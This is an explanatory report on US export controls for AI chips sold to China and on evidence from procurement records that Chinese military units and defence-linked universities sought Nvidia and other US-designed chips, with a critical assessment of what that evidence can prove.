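# China's dependence on US-designed chips: military purchases, Nvidia's market share and the leverage of export controls

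## What is a US-designed AI chip, and which ones may be sold to China?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations that AI models require. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), design most of the leading ones. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of these chips may go to Chinese buyers, and it has changed the limit several times. The claims that Chinese military hardware relies on US-designed chips and that Nvidia supplied most of the AI chips sold in China both depend on what counts as a US-designed chip. They also depend on the date, because a chip that a Chinese company could order freely one year might need a licence the next.

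### What AI chips do

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, mostly multiplies and adds big tables of numbers. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once, while an ordinary computer processor does only a few at a time. AI companies use such chips for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. A chip can be good at one and mediocre at the other, which became important when Nvidia began making special versions for China.

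Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for drawing video games, but their parallel design also suited neural networks. Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips are GPUs. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. They cannot match GPUs on large models, but they respond quickly, and engineers use them in radar, radio and other signal processing. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) have circuits fixed for a narrow job. Google's tensor processing units are ASICs, as are the Ascend chips of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company that competes with Nvidia in China.

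The Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) counts GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs among the advanced chips at issue. Figures for Nvidia's market share concern chips for AI work, mostly in data centres, but a military laboratory that buys an American FPGA for a radar also depends on a US-designed chip.

### Where a US-designed chip comes from

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, relies on companies in several countries. Nvidia, based in California, designed it but owns no chip factories, so TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes the processor in Taiwan. The chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mainly from SK Hynix in South Korea. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor, whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data.

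The software is also American. Developers have written a great deal of AI code on CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture), Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and a company that moves to another supplier has to adapt or rewrite that code. *What Happens to Nvidia If Jensen Huang Steps Down?* (Thoelcke, 2026) describes the community of CUDA developers as Nvidia's "moat". Jensen Huang, who promoted CUDA to those developers, co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and ran it until 12 November 2026, when Nvidia announced his resignation.

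"US-designed" refers to who owns a chip's design, wherever the chip was made. Domestic chips, meaning those that Chinese companies design, may also be made elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) from TSMC for its Ascend chips.

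The US can restrict exports of a chip made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which can apply American export controls to a product made abroad if its makers used American technology, software or equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department extended the rule in 2020 to cover chips that any firm in the world made for Huawei using such technology, software or equipment. In October 2022 the department added versions for advanced computing chips and supercomputers.

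### Rules about the buyer

The older of the two main kinds of export control restricts particular customers. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them controlled technology. The list includes Huawei and a number of Chinese supercomputing centres and chipmakers. Exporters also need a licence to send specified goods with both civilian and military uses to organisations on a separate Military End User list, which the department rebuilt in December 2020. Before that change, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had waived the licence requirement for Chinese military firms if the goods were for non-military purposes.

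The Commerce Department can still license exports to companies on the Entity List. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it reportedly licensed exports worth over $100 billion for Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Its guidance restricted some technologies and allowed others. For Huawei, it restricted 5G equipment but not 4G. A listing covers only the organisations it names. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and because the department never listed Honor, the new company could again license technology from American firms.

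Sellers do not always comply either. The department listed China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, in 2015, but the American company Cadence sold it chip-design tools between 2015 and 2021. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025.

These weaknesses help explain why the US government turned to restricting the chips themselves. The Congressional Research Service observes that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between military and civilian organisations, so an exporter may not know whom a purchase serves. A limit on the chip applies to every buyer in China, whether a missile institute or an online retailer.

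### Rules about the chip

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chip exports to China with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and design weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. The rule created a new control category for high-performance chips and set a "presumption of denial" for most licence applications, meaning that exporters should expect a refusal. It also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, four of which ran supercomputers that US officials believed served nuclear weapons work.

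The 2022 control covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (ArentFox Schiff, 2022) puts the data-rate threshold at a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to other chips. Large AI models run on many chips at once, so slow links waste some of the chips' power. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s but leaving the computing power largely intact. These chips were still useful, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on H800s.

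The department closed that route a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and introduced total processing performance (TPP), which remains the basic measure. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers used. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or just under 16,000. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch conversion of 12 million TPP to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which also works out to about 16,000 per chip.

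The 2023 rule placed a data-centre chip under the strictest control if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its "performance density" reached 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. A middle tier of weaker data-centre chips could go to China if the exporter gave notice and the department raised no objection within 25 days. The rule restricted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those for gaming, only if their TPP reached 4,800.

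Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around these thresholds. It has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the middle tier, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

The table gives the main steps up to January 2026.

| Date | US action | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences, with a presumption of denial, for powerful chips with links of 600 GB/s or more | Stops Nvidia's A100 and H100; Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800 |
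| October 2023, in force 17 November | TPP and density replace the link-speed test | Stops the A800 and H800; Nvidia responds with the H20, L20 and L2 |
| December 2024 | China-wide control on HBM sold separately | HBM already inside a permitted chip, such as the H20, stays legal |
| April 2025 | Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20 | Halts H20 sales |
| July to August 2025 | Government agrees to license sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Reopens sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 |
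| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces sales in return for a 25% fee | Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s | H200, MI325X and weaker chips |

The Congressional Research Service gives inconsistent dates for two events in 2025. Its timeline puts the H20 restriction in May, but a footnote cites an Nvidia filing of 9 April about the same restriction. It dates the reopening to July in one passage and August in another. According to the press reports it cites, AMD was preparing to resume sales in mid-July, the H20 licence came in early August and the 15% terms followed two days later.

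### Why the H20 caused trouble

TPP measures a chip's computing power but not its memory. In inference, a chip often spends more time fetching a model's numbers from memory than multiplying them, so fast memory can matter more than computing power. The H20 had a small fraction of the H100's TPP but kept its high-bandwidth memory, and the Institute for Progress calculated that it ran inference 20% faster than the banned H100. The institute was campaigning to stop the sales, so it had an interest in a high figure, but the effect of memory speed on inference is well understood, and the 2026 rule added a limit on memory bandwidth.

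Developers now also use inference to build models, both to produce training data and to teach models by trial and error. In spring 2025 three Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had more than $16 billion of H20s on order, about 1.3 million chips. The institute argued that the orders probably broke a rule against supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers, which applied even to chips below the TPP limits. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over some 500 data centres. Nvidia disclosed soon afterwards that the US government had restricted the exports on those grounds.

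The return of the H20 that summer also raised the question of whether the government may charge for export licences. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible obstacles. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the export-control statute bars the Commerce Department from collecting fees for licences.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

The next relaxation of the rules, for the H200, went much further. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same TPP, close to 16,000. That is nearly seven times the H20's figure and more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule presumed denial. Trump announced the change on 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made it formal, replacing the presumption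 of denial with a review of each application.

Exporters must show that sales to China will not make American customers wait longer for their orders. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

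The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments to China from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so an H200 for a Chinese customer must pass through the United States to qualify. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government also raised US tariffs on chips within the same performance thresholds. Together, the two measures would let Washington collect its share as an import duty, avoiding the constitutional objection to taxing exports.

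The Commerce Department's reasoning had also changed. In 2022 it wanted to keep advanced computing from China because of the technology's military uses. In January 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The department expects the rule to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year, and it can still reject any of them.

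Under the January rule, a Chinese company can generally seek an H200, an MI325X or something weaker through a licensed exporter. Licence applications for Nvidia's newer B200, whose TPP is well above 21,000, still face a presumption of denial. The buyer-based rules also still apply, so a chip's eligibility does not give access to a military user or an organisation on the Entity List. Renting banned chips in a foreign data centre became harder after 19 November 2026, when the restrictions described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) took effect. Beijing has also set its own limits on what Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, so US permission alone does not guarantee a sale.

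## Where does the claim that China's military relies on US chips come from?

The claim comes mainly from *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 policy brief by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They examined purchase notices from 2020 by state-owned arms companies and units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

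The brief appeared four months before the United States first restricted AI chips by their performance. It describes a period when a Chinese reseller could legally buy almost any Nvidia chip, so its findings are weak evidence about later years.

### From 66,000 records to 97 chips

Chinese military buyers advertise many of their purchases so that companies can compete for them. CSET had already collected 66,207 of these notices, dated between 30 March and 1 December 2020, for *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), an earlier study of what AI equipment the PLA was buying. The notices ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished combat drones. The table groups the counts by what a reader can learn from each kind of notice.

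| Kind of notice | Public | Confidential or secret | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, inquiries and calls for bids | 22,481 | 6,761 | What a buyer wanted |
| Contract awards | 18,573 | 2,513 | Which company won, and for what product |
| Changes, cancellations and other notices | 8,859 | 7,020 | Sometimes, that a purchase changed or fell through |

*Silicon Twist* relies on the contract awards. According to the technology journalist Ramish Zafar's summary in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, the study started with 66,321 notices, slightly more than the earlier study had counted, and 21,088 of these were awards. A keyword search for terms such as "GPU" and "microprocessor" left 323 contracts. Of those, 24 explicitly mentioned GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs, the kinds of chip used for AI. Only 11 of the 24 gave the number of units, so 97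 is probably an undercount even for these 24 contracts.

CSET's short summary lists 24 contracts and 97 individual chips, so two identical graphics cards in one order count as two. Some news reports got the figure wrong. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) described "97 public records" of purchases. The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022) referred to 97 "unique" chips, which sounds like 97 different models.

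Zafar and the Epoch Times also gave different dates for the same records. Zafar wrote that the data ran from March to December 2020, and the Epoch Times gave April to November. The records cover the eight months from April to November, plus the last two days of March and the first day of December.

### What the buyers ordered, and from whom

Nvidia and Xilinx, an American maker of FPGAs that AMD has since bought, designed most of the chips. One contract asked for four Intel processors, and a few chips came from Microsemi, another American company. The only chip from a Chinese company was an FPGA by Fudan Microelectronics. CSET marked it as a copy of a Xilinx product, according to CNX Software's *Fudan Micro JFM7K325T is a clone of AMD Embedded Kintex 7 325T*.

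The best-documented purchase is a contract from April 2020. The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, a research institution under the Central Military Commission, chose Sitonholy (Tianjin) to supply Titan V graphics cards, which were desktop cards that Nvidia sold to researchers and enthusiasts. Nvidia's website listed Sitonholy as a partner, and the company called itself an "elite-level partner" and authorised distributor. Most of its business seems to have been civilian, since its customers reportedly included 80% of the Chinese universities working on AI. The academy didn't have to deal with Nvidia because it could buy the cards from a Chinese distributor, and Nvidia may not have known who the customer was.

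The second example is less clear. In August 2020, Beijing Hengsheng Technology won a contract to supply Nvidia TX1 and Xilinx Virtex-7 chips to a subsidiary of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which makes rockets and satellites. The two contact email addresses in Beijing Hengsheng's financial filings also belonged to dozens of other technology consultancies in Beijing. CSET's researchers suspected it was a front company, but an agent who handles paperwork for many small firms could also explain the shared addresses.

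These orders also show how loosely the term "AI chip" can be used. CSET wrote that only chips made at 12 nanometres or below, a measure of how advanced the manufacturing process is, were suitable for cutting-edge neural networks. The Titan V just meets that standard, but the TX1, a small module for robots and drones, is a 20-nanometre chip, and the Virtex-7 is a 28-nanometre one. The Virtex-7 is also an FPGA, which an aerospace company might want for a radar rather than for training AI. The Virtex-7 order is still evidence of dependence on American chips, but weaker evidence of dependence on them for AI.

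### Why the suppliers were not on US lists

In each case the buyer gave the contract to a Chinese intermediary. The authors identified seven of them, based in Beijing, Tianjin, Zhengzhou, Hangzhou and Xi'an. None appeared on the Entity List, which already included about 500 Chinese organisations, or on the Military End User List. This was typical of the PLA's AI suppliers. A 2021 study by Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 companies selling AI equipment to the Chinese military and found only 8% of them on US export-control or sanctions lists. Most of the 273 were private technology companies founded after 2010.

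Small resellers that supply the Chinese military are hard for US officials to identify. A reseller may sell to hundreds of universities and only occasionally to a military institute, and the evidence of a military sale may be a single notice in Chinese on a procurement website. Fedasiuk, the lead author at CSET, told the news site FedScoop that the US government needed more analysts who could read Chinese. Listing a reseller might not achieve much anyway, because another could take over its contracts, and the authors compared the task to a game of "whack-a-mole".

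Even a complete list of military suppliers would have left a bigger gap in export controls. The paper concluded that probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from the United States or any other government. Most were GPUs, which were not controlled at the time. The American rule on military end users did not cover chips made abroad and shipped from outside the United States, and TSMC and Samsung made most US-designed AI chips in Taiwan and South Korea. Other countries restricted only certain FPGAs.

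The Chinese buyers seem to have made these purchases legally, so the Epoch Times was misleading when it wrote that the Chinese government was "bypassing" US controls. Legal purchases would be more awkward for American policy than smuggling.

In April 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024) put Sitonholy on the Entity List for acquiring and trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. The bureau listed three other Chinese companies on similar grounds. According to The Japan Times (2024), Kevin Kurland, an export enforcement official, told a Senate subcommittee that the four were involved in providing AI chips to Chinese military modernisation programmes and military intelligence users. One of them, Beijing Anwise, also appears in CSET's older data as the winner of a software-testing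 contract from the Academy of Military Sciences in March 2020.

The listing supports CSET's account of Sitonholy, but the bureau did not publish its evidence and may have relied partly on the same public records as CSET. The listing came four years after the Titan V contract.

### What purchase records can and cannot prove

Procurement records are useful because the buyers wrote them for their own purposes. A military laboratory that requests a particular Nvidia card is willing to spend money on it, so the request is better evidence than a general's speech about the future of AI. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* applied this method to later contracts, and journalists use it too. The method has several weaknesses, some of which matter a great deal for the claim about American chips.

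First, a contract award is only a promise to deliver. CSET could not confirm that any of the 97 chips arrived, although it judged the suppliers capable of providing them. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, gave the same warning about its own study of Nvidia's Chinese partners. Deals do fall through, and 2,845 of the notices in CSET's collection announced a change or cancellation. The short summary of *Silicon Twist* claimed that the contracts "prove" the Chinese military gets American chips through intermediaries, but they prove only that it ordered them that way. Sitonholy very likely delivered, since it was an established distributor selling a card that was legal to buy, but that is an inference.

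Fedasiuk and colleagues also noted that the notices give very little information about a product's specifications or intended use. The type of buyer offers a clue to the use. Of the 18,354 public equipment contracts they examined, the PLA's service branches awarded 3,726, and state arms companies, military research institutes and regional commands awarded the rest. Graphics cards at a research academy might run experiments that never lead to a weapon.

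The secret contracts are a larger problem. The 2021 study counted 2,513 confidential or secret awards, about one in eight, while Zafar reported a figure of close to 2,000 from *Silicon Twist*. The buyers had also classified just over half of the notices that set out technical requirements. The public AI contracts in the 2021 study were small, averaging $240,000 with a maximum of $3 million, so the study suggested that the PLA's major programmes were probably classified or missing from the data. A military would be most careful to hide its most important computers, and it could have bought different chips for them than those in the public contracts.

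Ninety-seven chips would fill about a dozen servers with eight chips each. The study estimated that China bought between $2.5 billion and $5 billion worth of AI chips in 2021, and 97 chips are a negligible part of that market. The figure doesn't show how many American chips the PLA owned. The study fairly describes itself as "a limited but detailed look".

The search would also have missed chips that came inside finished products. CSET found that the PLA often buys complete AI systems from private companies and universities, which use American chips themselves. In November 2020, for example, a PLA unit ordered a multilingual text-processing system from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech, whose products used Nvidia processors including the Tesla P40. A notice for that kind of purchase need not mention chips. The 97 chips therefore probably understate how much the military used American designs, though finished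 systems could also contain Chinese chips that the search missed.

The absence of Chinese AI chips from the 24 contracts is the weakest part of the evidence. Even if those contracts had been a random sample of all the PLA's AI chip purchases, finding none for Chinese chips would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with Chinese chips appearing in as many as 12% of such contracts. The sample was not random, because it left out secret projects, where buyers would have had most reason to avoid foreign hardware.

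However, according to an Epoch Times article republished by the American Security Council Foundation, some contracts did mention Chinese chip companies such as Huawei's HiSilicon, but mostly for ordinary processors and never for AI chips. Since military buyers were willing to name Chinese chipmakers in public, the absence of Chinese AI chips is somewhat more telling. It is reasonable to conclude that these chips were rare in the PLA's open purchasing in 2020, but not that the military had none.

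Even complete records would not show whether the PLA relied on American chips or merely preferred them. In 2020 Nvidia's products were better than the Chinese alternatives, worked with existing software and were legal to buy, so most customers would have chosen them. CSET wrote that the PLA's progress in AI "largely depends on continued access" to AI chips. That may well have been right, but the contracts only show what buyers chose while they could still buy American chips freely. To test for dependence, a researcher would have to see what happened when the chips became hard to get, or look inside the weapons.

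### What the authors recommended

The paper rejects two ways to cut off the PLA. It argues that targeting suppliers one by one would fail because there are too many possible sellers and the chips are too hard to track. It also argues that a policy aimed only at the PLA and the big state arms companies would miss the private firms and universities that sell the military finished systems.

The second was a full embargo on AI chips for China. They expected Taiwan and South Korea to resist it, and they warned that a sudden ban could have "potentially catastrophic consequences" for the American chip industry. China consumed about 25% of the world's AI chips. NicolasR noted in *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report* that AMD, Nvidia and Intel each earned between 25% and 27% of their 2021 revenue there. Those figures cover everything the companies sold in China, including ordinary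 processors and gaming cards, so a ban on AI chips alone would have cost them less.

Instead, the authors wanted the Commerce Department to work with the countries that manufacture chips to control them by their physical and technical features. Taiwan and South Korea would help screen buyers before the chips left their factories, and Fedasiuk expected both governments to be receptive. The department would also publish the list of emerging and foundational technologies that a 2018 law required, and include high-end chips on it. Fedasiuk doubted that controls would make China try harder to build its own chips, because its efforts already seemed "dialed up to 11".

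A control based on a chip's features applies to every buyer in the country, so this proposal would work much like an embargo on chips above the threshold. The economic damage would depend on where the government set that threshold. The authors were not certain that the United States should try to restrict the PLA's chips at all, and wrote that the question had too many unknowns to answer with confidence.

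The Commerce Department began to control exports of AI chips by their features in October 2022, without waiting for Taiwan and South Korea to agree.

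## Did the military keep seeking US chips after the controls?

PLA units kept requesting Nvidia chips by name after October 2022, including models that exporters could no longer send to China without a licence. Universities that do military research were still buying and renting such chips in autumn 2026. The evidence is much more extensive than the 24 contracts from 2020, but it too consists mostly of requests and awards, so it shows demand more clearly than deliveries.

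### Three kinds of buyer

News reports about "the Chinese military" often combine three kinds of customer. The most direct is the PLA itself, including its research bodies and operational units such as those of the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) belongs in this group even though it teaches students, because it is a military institution. So does the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes as one of the Cyberspace Force's principal research institutes.

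Defence companies are the state-owned groups that make aircraft, missiles and ships, together with their subsidiaries. Defence-linked universities are civilian institutions that also do research for the armed forces. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which include Beihang University in Beijing and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. These universities also have ordinary departments, so a chip that one of them buys may serve a missile project or a student's thesis. A chip ordered by a Cyberspace Force unit much more clearly benefits the military.

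### WireScreen's count of PLA requests

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, published the largest collection of chip requests in June 2026. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), its press announcement, covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular AI chip. The buyers included the Cyberspace Force, the Rocket Force and the Air Force, along with NUDT and the Jiangnan Institute, both on the Entity List.

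| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | Share of 540 | US control on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | 33% | From October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | 13% | From November 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | 11% | From October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | 3% | From November 2023 |

The Wire China reported that nearly half of the requests were for the A100 and A800, which matches the counts of 177 and 70 out of 540, or about 46%. That is close to the highest share the figures allow, because WireScreen counted "more than" 540 records and a record naming both chips would be counted twice. At least one cyber unit bought both models in a single run in 2023.

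The four chips account for at most 322 records, or 60%. WireScreen's announcement does not break down the other 218 or more.

These totals run from 2019, so they may include requests made before the controls. Buyers could order an A100 legally until October 2022, and some of its 177 records probably date from before then. WireScreen says the 70 records for the A800 accumulated during the year or so when Nvidia could sell that chip to China. The 58 records for the H100 are better evidence of demand for banned hardware, because the chip came out in 2022, the year of the first control, and few of its records can be older than the ban. WireScreen also found H100 and H800 records from after the October 2023 rule.

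The Times reported that the PLA had "stepped up" its efforts after the restrictions. WireScreen's announcement gives only totals for the whole period, so readers cannot use it to check whether those efforts increased.

According to the announcement's title, the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. John Costello, a former US cyber policy official who wrote the study, told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. His claim goes further than his evidence. The Times reports that the records include cases in which suppliers agreed to deliver chips but do not document final delivery. The Wire China also reports that they do not show whether controlled items reached the military.

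Some of the chips very probably arrived. Buyers kept naming the same models for years, which would be odd if suppliers had never been able to provide them. But this is an inference from buyers' behaviour, and nobody can estimate the number of chips from it.

WireScreen also claimed that the buyers were "operational, not academic" units. The buyer in its largest contract was NUDT, a university, but some of the others were clearly operational. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100 chips that could run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023 alongside security equipment from four American companies, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. WireScreen thought this unit was building a range for practising attacks, where it would need the same equipment that its targets use.

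The sample also cannot show what fraction of the PLA's AI chips were American, because Costello's team collected records about high-end chips and computing, and about six in seven of those records do not include a chip model. The Times noted that the Jamestown Foundation, a policy group, had found military contracts for suppliers that used Huawei's AI chips as a selling point.

### The largest contract may not involve US chips

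The largest contract WireScreen identified is worth 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million). NUDT awarded it to Digital China, a technology distributor listed in Shenzhen, for a cluster of 474 linked servers. The announcement includes the contract among its findings about American chips but does not name the processors.

Digital China could have supplied either American or Chinese hardware. Its Shenzhou Kuntai brand sells general-purpose servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors and AI servers that combine Kunpeng with Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In autumn 2024 Digital China was among the winning candidates in a China Telecom tender for about 156,000 servers, two-thirds of which had to be domestic models. Its product range would make it a natural choice for a military buyer that wanted to avoid American chips.

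The price, about 835,000 yuan per node, is consistent with several kinds of server. In records from 2026 that Reuters reviewed, Chinese universities paid about 86,000 yuan for an A100 and 122,000 for an A800. Eight of either would cost between 690,000 and 980,000 yuan, so each node could be a server with eight older Nvidia chips. It could also be an Ascend server, or a machine with expensive ordinary processors and fast networking. An eight-chip H100 server looks unlikely, because the chips alone would cost about two million yuan at the price Shenzhen University paid.

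The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) does sometimes insist on Chinese hardware. Its *比价文件* (2026), an April request for price quotations, specifies a processor from the Chinese designer Phytium and support for the Chinese operating system Kylin. But the order was for one portable server with a built-in screen and a wheeled case, and no AI chip, so it is weak evidence of what the cluster contains. Until someone publishes the cluster's specifications, the $55 million should not count as spending on US chips. If the nodes contain Ascend processors, WireScreen's largest contract is an example of the PLA managing without Nvidia.

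### What PLA units wanted the chips for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET's Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests invite bids before the PLA awards any contract, so they are weaker evidence of delivery than contracts are.

Their February 2026 paper reports that the PLA was seeking chips from Nvidia and AMD but gives no count, because they concentrated on command, surveillance and targeting and left most semiconductor requests for later work. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which they took as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Their definition of "AI-related" also included virtual reality equipment and smart manufacturing, so the 9,000 requests were not all attempts to obtain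 chips.

In April, McFaul and Bresnick returned to the subject in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which reports hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Only some of the chips were under export control. The article describes three of the requests in some detail. It argues for limiting China's access, and appeared as a congressional committee prepared to debate tighter controls.

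In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. It wanted to use two Chinese language models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, in research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Such modelling usually predicts how an object looks to radar or heat sensors, which matters to designers of stealth aircraft and missile seekers.

The DeepSeek model's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. With sixteen chips, enough to fill two standard servers, the laboratory could therefore run several copies of the model or adapt it with its own data, but it could not have trained a leading model from scratch.

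In July 2025 another request specified a server with H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggested weapons modelling as one possible use, but the phrase could describe many other things. The US government had halted H20 sales that spring and did not allow them again until that summer.

In an earlier request, from July 2024, a PLA unit sought to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required bidders to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Core-hours usually measure time on ordinary processors, so most of the work may not have needed Nvidia chips.

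McFaul and Bresnick also described PLA units asking for systems built on DeepSeek's models, which the company had trained on US-designed chips. In August 2025, one unit requested such a system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. A unit like that benefits from American chips without owning any, and a search of chip orders would not reveal this.

They were more cautious than WireScreen, writing that the data did not allow them to assess the scale of the PLA's use of US chips and that many of the requests required domestic technology. But the February paper cites none of its source documents because they are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check individual cases.

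### Defence companies

The evidence since 2022 is most limited for defence companies. In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's public directory of partners in China with procurement data from WireScreen. Of more than 120 partners, at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States had restricted for their military ties. The customers included subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors, as well as five of the Seven Sons and one PLA unit.

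The magazine counted a contract if the buyer was on the Entity List, belonged to a sanctioned defence contractor, or had its name hidden in the records, usually a sign of a sensitive state organisation. It left out defence-related buyers that the US had not restricted, so more than 23 partners may have sold to the defence sector.

However, the review is weak evidence of chip sales, because the magazine could not establish that every deal included Nvidia products. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or for products matching their specifications, but the review would also count a partner that sold storage equipment to a listed university. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000. Nvidia said that any company could join its partner network and that membership did not mean receiving its products.

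Some partners had links to the defence industry beyond any contracts. Changkuai Computing, a server company that Nvidia lists as a partner, has applied for ten patents, all naming the same three people. The same three names appear on patents from Sugon, a server and supercomputer maker that the US government has accused of building supercomputers for the PLA. Changkuai's website also uses a registration number belonging to Hygon, a chip company whose largest shareholder is Sugon. Hygon and Sugon have both been on the Entity List since 2019. These overlaps do not prove common control, but they would give an exporter good reason to ask questions.

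### Defence-linked universities

In August 2024 C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, reported that 12 state-affiliated organisations had bought restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. Some were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large state universities and research institutions. C4ADS had reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation. The New York Times' *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* put the total at more than a dozen.

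According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, at least seven universities that support the armed forces or the defence industry had sought access to the H200, which Washington had begun to license for other Chinese customers by June 2026. Beihang's cyber science school and Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school were each pursuing a lease. The earliest request Bloomberg found dated from June 2025, six months before President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales.

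Bloomberg also counted more than 25 military-linked universities and laboratories that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, including six institutions on the Commerce Department's blacklist. Its records for this group go back to 2011, more than a decade before the controls, so the count doesn't show how many institutions bought chips in defiance of them.

The number also depends on the definition of "military-linked". Bloomberg included the Seven Sons, institutions under US restrictions, and those with joint research, academic programmes or signed agreements with the PLA or the defence sector. It excluded universities that had only hosted a PLA visit or taken part in recruitment. The count can therefore include institutions whose ties, such as a joint academic programme, are much looser than missile research.

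Bloomberg found no evidence of export-control violations and no sign that the universities wanted large numbers of chips. Many sought a single server with eight chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, called this "research lab-scale" but said that one such server was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, for cyber operations or autonomous weapons.

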